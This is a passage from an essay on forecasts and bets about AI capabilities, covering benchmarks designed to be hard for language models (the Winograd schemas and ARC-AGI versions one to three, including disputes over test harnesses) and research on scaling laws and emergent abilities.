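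Few people took up the offer, but this is poor evidence that readers privately doubted rapid progress. Several readers pointed out that someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has little reason to tie up money until then. One suggestion was that the sceptic pay at the start and get the money back with interest if the world survived.

### A mathematician's concession

By March 2025 Besiroglu, who had cofounded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, was betting on faster progress. His opponent was Litt, a University of Toronto professor who had been using social media to mock inflated claims about automation and expected AI to take perhaps a couple of decades to produce high-quality mathematical research. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost, so Litt needed at least a 75%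 chance of winning to break even.

Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms of the bet. By March 2030, the best models would have to write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025. They would get no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of inference compute per paper. Litt, who would be the judge, explained that the budget was a rough estimate of what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it, and that he would lean towards Besiroglu in an unclear case.

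In February 2026 Litt said, "I now expect to lose this bet," according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, a few days after OpenAI announced new results on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, far below the bet's limit. But number theory is not among the fields it lists, and Litt said in the interview that the event he had bet against "still has not happened", though he expected it very soon. His concession is therefore a forecast, made by a well-informed opponent who had a financial reason to hold out.

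Litt had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, he saw strong work on "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He thought models still lacked many of the skills people use in research, but were far enough ahead in other ways to manage without them. If he is right, a critic can correctly identify a skill that a model lacks and still be wrong about which tasks it will be unable to do as a result.

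In the discussion below Besiroglu's terms, Litt had also written that if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis before 2030, people should expect the question to be settled in Besiroglu's favour. In November 2026 Anthropic's models, working with Levent Alpöge, proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as noting that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. If Litt had not already conceded, he would have had to decide how much Alpöge's guidance mattered and whether the budget applied.

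### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The largest of these bets is still open. Marcus and Brundage announced it on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

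Odds of 10:1 would normally mean that Brundage put his chances above 91%, but they are weaker evidence of his confidence here because both men promised to donate their own sum whatever happens. The result decides only who picks the charities. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

A panel that both men accept will judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. In the table, "open" means neither Marcus nor an outside commentator has counted the task as done.

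| Task | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers | Open |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Perhaps done, by one outside grading |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Open |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open, with partial successes |
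| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Probably done, by one reader's estimate |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Open |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition | Open |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition | Open, with a possible candidate |
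| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Open, with partial successes |

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. But the forum writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year, thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025, and one of her readers replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably manage the programming task too. Neither described a test under the bet's rules. Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and jessicata marked that prediction correct.

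The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* the following month in roughly 50 hours. Both games are old and famous, whereas Marcus and Brundage asked for success at almost any new game. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, come closer to that criterion.

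The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on tasks 9 and 10. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Models can clearly write formal mathematics on a huge scale, but task 10 asks for faithful translations of other people's proofs. A later clarification set the test at twenty papers from different areas, all of which must be translated correctly. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a scenario in which cheap and effective translation arrives in 2028, though Litt stresses that it is not a prediction. He adds that some existing formal versions differ from the English text in ways readers may miss. For task 9, the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and how much human involvement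 is too much.

Because Brundage needs eight successes, he loses if AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, even if it can do everything else on the list. Marcus could therefore win while models follow films, write sound legal briefs and build large programs as well as people do. A win for Brundage would be more informative, because both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

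### Forecasts without a stake

In 2022, Alexander turned down Marcus's bet about GPT-4 but published five probabilities. He gave a 97% chance that before 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than the best of 2022. That has happened, since Marcus accepted in 2023 that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 and described GPT-6 Astra as "pretty impressive" based on early reports. Alexander deserves little credit for the forecast because it was easy.

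He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, there would be a model that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested that it might beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. GPT-4's perfect score on the old prompts is some evidence for this, but a proper test would give new questions to both the model and ten-year-olds. Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* sets a harder standard for models to meet by the end of 2026. It resolves yes if even one reasoning task remains that most literate people can learn quickly and solve with pen and paper, but that the top models cannot.

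Alexander's other three forecasts concern the first system that most people agree is AGI. He gave a 90% chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it would also be built without deliberately adding Marcus's neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because people still disagree about whether AGI exists. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has made claims about GPT-6 Astra being AGI, which Marcus disputes.

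Astra also shows why the 66% forecast may be hard to score. The organisation behind ARC-AGI reported that Astra built compact symbolic models of the environments it was exploring, and Marcus called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But if Astra learned to do this in training, without special machinery added by its developers, the result wouldn't count against Alexander's forecast. Marcus noted that outsiders don't know much about how the system works.

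Some people have marked their own dated predictions about model limits as wrong. In 2023 jessicata wrote about a puzzle that asks for a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and two where a word appears three times in a row. She expected that models might solve it by 2025 but would probably still fail at a similar puzzle that people find easy. She later marked her prediction false and said that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. She gave no list of similar puzzles, so her verdict rests on judgement rather than measurement.

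Most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded were wrong in the other direction, expecting too much progress. Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. She cautioned that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect rapid progress, so her collection can't show whether forecasters in general expect too much.

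The author of Planned Obsolescence used a more balanced design in January 2026. In each of five areas, the author named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that had about a 20% chance. These were the grades in mid-August:

| Area | 80% forecast | Grade | 20% forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
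| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Met "in spirit" |

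If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had completed two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones, with more than four months left. The author estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Ten forecasts are too few to measure the pace precisely, and the author relied heavily on two of the models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to find and judge the evidence.

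The grade for the forecast about the mathematics paper depends on what the task was meant to test. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people doubted that an agent could explain such a result well enough to write the paper alone. The author mainly had the mathematics in mind and counted the forecast as wrong in spirit.

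The author also acknowledged choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Party planning was an exception. The author found no convincing case of an agent organising a whole party, although every step seemed within the models' reach. A wedding was much further off, and the author expected weak reliability and judgement to be the main obstacles.

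## Tests designed to be hard for language models

Many of these bets and forecasts rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Most benchmark makers want tasks that current systems fail. A few have also explained in advance which ability the systems lack and why they should keep failing without it. If a system then succeeds, the makers have to work out whether it has the ability or can do the tasks without it.

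### Pronouns that need common sense

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built from pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the second replaces "large" with "small". "It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

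A program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must identify what the pronoun refers to. Changing a single word reverses the answer, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from which words tend to appear together. He reasoned that a program would then need common sense, in this case the knowledge that large things don't fit into small ones. People get about 95% right.

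For years programs did little better than guessing. In the only official contest, held in 2016, the best of six entrants scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) says the first better-than-chance result on the original Winograd sentences came in 2018, with a score of 57.1%. Researchers then tried language models pretrained on large amounts of text, usually with some extra training on similar questions, and the best score rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

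Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2022) recount this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis had written most of the test's sentences, and Vid Kocijan had built the system that scored 72.5% while he was a graduate student. The group concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense.

They gave several reasons. One was that some of the test sentences broke the rules. In one sentence, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. A program can correctly choose the roof because roofs and repairs often appear together in text. Other researchers had found 37 such sentences among the 273. But that flaw can't explain the later scores. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average about 57%, which is close to the 2018 result and far below 90%.

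Other experiments provide stronger evidence against the models. When researchers tightened the scoring and changed the format and the training data, existing models scored significantly lower. Kocijan and colleagues note that these experiments covered only models trained on labelled examples. They thought their own main mistake was assuming that a machine must use common sense to interpret a pronoun because people do.

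Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had raised this objection before models did well on the challenge. In a February 2011 email to Davis, he predicted that it would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the sentences without any understanding. GPT-3's trouble with dry cleaning and grape juice in 2020 also suggests that a high score on the pronoun test did not mean a model had general common sense, although GPT-3 was not the model that had scored 90%.

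Kocijan and colleagues recommended tests with freer answers, though they accepted that these would be harder to mark. Their examples included answering open questions about a long document and doing a new task explained in words, both of which people now routinely ask chatbots to do.

### Chollet's grids

Chollet (2019) raised a more basic objection to tests of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a fixed task can't measure a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. People have to learn chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks that are new to it.

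Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three examples, each showing a grid before and after a change. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new case, including its height, width and the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though the solver gets three attempts. The rules use only ideas that Chollet considered close to innate, such as objects, contact, symmetry and small numbers. He kept 200 of the puzzles private.

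He expected existing methods to fail because deep learning usually needs many similar examples, but each of his puzzles has its own rule and only a few examples. He wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the benchmark, and he thought a solver would probably have to search for a short program that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid. He called his claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative" and warned that the puzzles might have shortcuts that required no intelligence.

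The winner of a 2020 contest found a shortcut, solving about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run contests on the benchmark, wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that brute-force methods of this kind could eventually reach up to 50%. Language models did far worse, so Chollet's prediction held for five years even as they passed other exams. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024.

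In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles, at about $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much inference compute, or about $4,560 per puzzle, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

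Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He still held that the earlier GPT models store millions of small programs and run whichever one fits the prompt, so they fail when none fits. He thought o3 could assemble a new program by searching through possible chains of thought, though he said he was speculating about how it worked.

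He also wrote that the result "proves that architecture is everything". "Architecture" seems to be the wrong word, since reasoning models are still the same kind of network as GPT-4. His narrower claim about pretraining has held up better. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, new models that answered without reasoning first still performed poorly on the 2019 puzzles.

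### Harder grids

When Chollet announced o3's result, he also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on a second version of the benchmark, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. ARC Prize released that version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out that a shape stands for something else, such as a small shape that shows how to recolour a larger one. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the first version.

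Chollet was right about o3, which scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper in which he and his colleagues introduced the test. OpenAI had by then released a different version of o3 from the one tested in December 2024, so the change of model may explain part of the fall from 75.7%. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, at 37.6%. Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% six months later, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

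Much smaller systems also improved. ARC Prize's annual contest requires entrants to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes its author's own entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. In that system, several copies of an open model independently wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples, and another step then inspected and revised the results. This is fairly close to the program search Chollet recommended in 2019, except that a language model proposed the programs.

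ARC Prize suspects that the leading models had already trained on ARC-style puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could exploit such familiarity by having a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would be very different from ones the model had already seen.

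The foundation believes this happened to both versions, whether or not developers intended it. If so, part of the models' scores came from practice, as Chollet had warned, even though he had tried to choose puzzles that were hard to generate automatically. The colour numbers are good evidence that Gemini was trained on ARC data, but they don't show that it was trained on the hidden puzzles, or how much the practice raised its score.

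### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them hidden. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

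The foundation expected models to fail because it thought they reasoned well only in fields that their training covered and where a program could check the answers. A new game meets neither condition. The foundation also expected even a model that finished a game to need many more actions than a person would.

The scoring therefore depends on efficiency. If the median person who completed a level took *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more toward the total. A total of 1% therefore does not mean that the model won one game in a hundred.

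When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation dropped games that did not meet this standard. OpenAI later estimated from the published play records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

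### What the software around a model may do

To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each grid, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize at first gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and refused to publish official scores from harnesses designed for the benchmark because it had evidence that such scores could mislead. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores from these harnesses partly reflected the ingenuity of the people who wrote them.

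In July 2026 OpenAI objected that even the plain harness was not neutral. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

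OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. This comparison is sound because the model and the games stayed the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which is a poor comparison because Opus 5 played hidden games, which are harder.

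Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were still off limits, but that settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported both the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one using its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and one using a "provider adapter", which also lets the model use its developer's system for keeping its reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table gives results for some of the main models.

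| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – | – |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% or 87.5% | – | – | – |
| o3 | May 2025 | – | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
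| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported a standard score of 79% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal reported 81.2% in December.

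ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for. With the adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and each run cost less. It also beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize had not expected.

The harness can't be the whole explanation for Astra's score, contrary to the critical reading in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help with its memory in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Astra evidently learned the games far better than Sol did, although it needed a working memory to show this.

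Whether a score of 100% refutes the original claim depends on what the claim was. Under the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's definition, a system beats the benchmark if it matches human efficiency, on average, across private games it has not seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, so systems built on language models can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people. The other 55 hidden games are for contest entrants, who must run their systems offline, and the best entrant scored 72.56% on them.

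The narrower claim that language models cannot solve the games with the standard harness has not yet been refuted. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to do so. But the standard harness is a strange condition for comparing models with people, since the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter gives a fairer comparison. Letting a model write and run code would be less fair, because the testers had no such tool. ARC Prize treats results obtained that way as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

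Astra may have practised on similar games, which is a more serious concern than whether it memorised the test games themselves. The public games had been available for more than five months when Astra appeared, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize reduced this risk by deliberately making the hidden games different from the public ones. No evidence like Gemini's colour numbers has emerged for Astra, but outsiders can't inspect its training data.

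### New versions and the remaining gap

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice, each time with one that the leading models failed. The foundation says the series measures a "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and that the test has to change as the gap does. In 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By that standard, a new version is a fair way to test whether such tasks still exist, even though replacing the benchmark looks like moving the goalposts.

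*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a near-zero score at launch is partly a result of how the makers chose the tasks. Such a score shows that some tasks of this kind exist, but not how common they are. The time each version lasted is more informative. The first lasted five years, until o3. Scores on the second reached nearly 90% about 15 months after its release, and scores on the third rose from 0.5% to 99.9% with the adapter in less than six months. Either such tasks are getting harder to find or developers are getting quicker at preparing for them.

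Chollet also now reads less into success on the benchmark. In 2019 he suggested that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence from a handful of demonstrations. After o3's score he stressed that passing the benchmark did not amount to AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He had labelled the 2019 suggestion as speculation, but a reader of the original paper could reasonably have expected a high score to mean more.

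According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people also find that hard, a model's failure would no longer show the kind of gap Chollet described.

A high score also doesn't show what a model can do outside the benchmark. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus expects models to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where a program can check the answer. People's scores on puzzle tests predict how well they do on many other mental tasks. Chollet hoped the same would be true of machines that solved his puzzles, but he listed the lack of evidence for this as one of the benchmark's weaknesses.

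The 2026 scores are a reason to doubt that a model's score on these tests predicts what it can do elsewhere. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished *Pokémon FireRed*, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's games, partly because of the harness, the software that connected it to them. A score of 100% could be just as poor a guide to whether GPT-6.2 Astra can do other tasks, such as organising a wedding.

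## How much of the improvement comes from size

A 2026 chatbot differs from GPT-3 in its training data, its post-training, the reasoning it writes before answering, the software around it and usually its size, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. To isolate the effect of size, researchers train a family of models by the same method, varying only the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, and compare the results.

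### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, the usual score for prediction. To compute it, a program takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A lower loss means better prediction. When the models had enough data and a suitable number of parameters, the loss L fell with training compute C according to a power law:

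L(C) ∝ C^(−α), with α ≈ 0.05

Under the scaling law, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. GPT-3's predicted loss is roughly 1.75, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 17%. With ten times the compute, that would rise to about 21%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

These returns were small but very regular. Kaplan and colleagues found that the law held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A short, wide network and a tall, narrow one with the same number of parameters differed in loss by only a few percent, which is good evidence that size has an effect of its own. They expected the curve to flatten eventually, since the loss can't reach zero, but saw no sign of it.

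Kaplan's group recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same timetable in every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

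Hoffmann's group tested their conclusion by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Google DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, yet it did better on a large range of tasks and scored more than seven points higher on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Anyone who judged progress by parameter counts alone would have expected Gopher to do better.

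Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text by a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

More parameters shrink the second term and more text shrinks the third. (The exponents differ from Kaplan's α.) Nothing shrinks E, the randomness of language itself, because even a perfect model can't predict which of two equally suitable words a writer will choose.

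Later work has made the formula look less exact. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that the published constants do not fit the original data well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to fifty times the compute, and the predictions got worse as the gap grew. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the constants also depend on the type of network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any such law as a local summary of experiments, not as a theorem. The laws therefore support a forecast that somewhat more compute will lower the loss somewhat, but they don't predict which questions a model will then be able to answer.

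### How a smooth gain can look like a sudden ability

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^k.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

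A model that gets 90% of single steps right fails a 100-step task almost every time. A later model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds on about a third of attempts, and one with 99.9% succeeds on about 90%. A critic who looks only at the full task sees failure turn into success, while accuracy on single steps appears to improve steadily. The critic can also keep finding failures by setting longer tasks. Even at 99.9% per step, a model almost never completes 10,000 steps, and adding a few discs to a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi can make the solution that long. These figures assume that the model can't notice and repair a mistake, so they fit a model that answers immediately better than one that checks its work.

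This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted them. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and needed 175 billion for numbers of four or five digits.

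One of their cases comes unusually close to testing a limit claim directly. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design, which processes text only from left to right, might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design, but its score rose significantly, to above chance, between the 62-billion-parameter version and the 540-billion-parameter version, which used about ten times the compute.

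Size was the main difference between those two versions of PaLM, so the suspected design flaw was not a barrier. It's less clear what the larger model had gained. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) had complained that OpenAI used very poor prompts for this benchmark. Larger models are better at working out what task a prompt describes, and people easily mistake that for getting better at the task. A commenter on the post, janus, found that the same GPT-3 model correctly sorted lists of five whole numbers 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in English, and 76% of the time when it imitated the documentation of a computer program.

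In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how answers are scored. They rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. The ability seemed to appear abruptly as size increased when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but performance improved smoothly when they counted how many digits needed correcting. Small tests can also hide weak abilities, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions. When they generated many more test questions, they found that even the smallest of the four models was right more often than chance.

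The same group found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise, so a tiny shift in probability can change the score from zero to one. When the group scored Google's LaMDA models by the probabilities themselves, the sudden jumps disappeared.

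Some jumps still appear under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the right answer. Their scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that, at a given difficulty, a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. This size threshold doesn't depend on the scoring, but one artificial task doesn't show how often ordinary tasks have one.

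Both sides accept that the larger models could do sums that the smaller ones got wrong. They disagree about whether the improvement was gradual or sudden, which affects what a critic can conclude from a score of zero. If models are getting steadily better at the individual steps while still scoring zero, the limit is probably temporary. A critic who claims that a limit is lasting should therefore measure the steps, or the probability of the right answer, over a wide range of model sizes. Enthusiasts, however, may not know when a limit will be passed. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on several of their tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise.

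### Tasks on which larger models did worse

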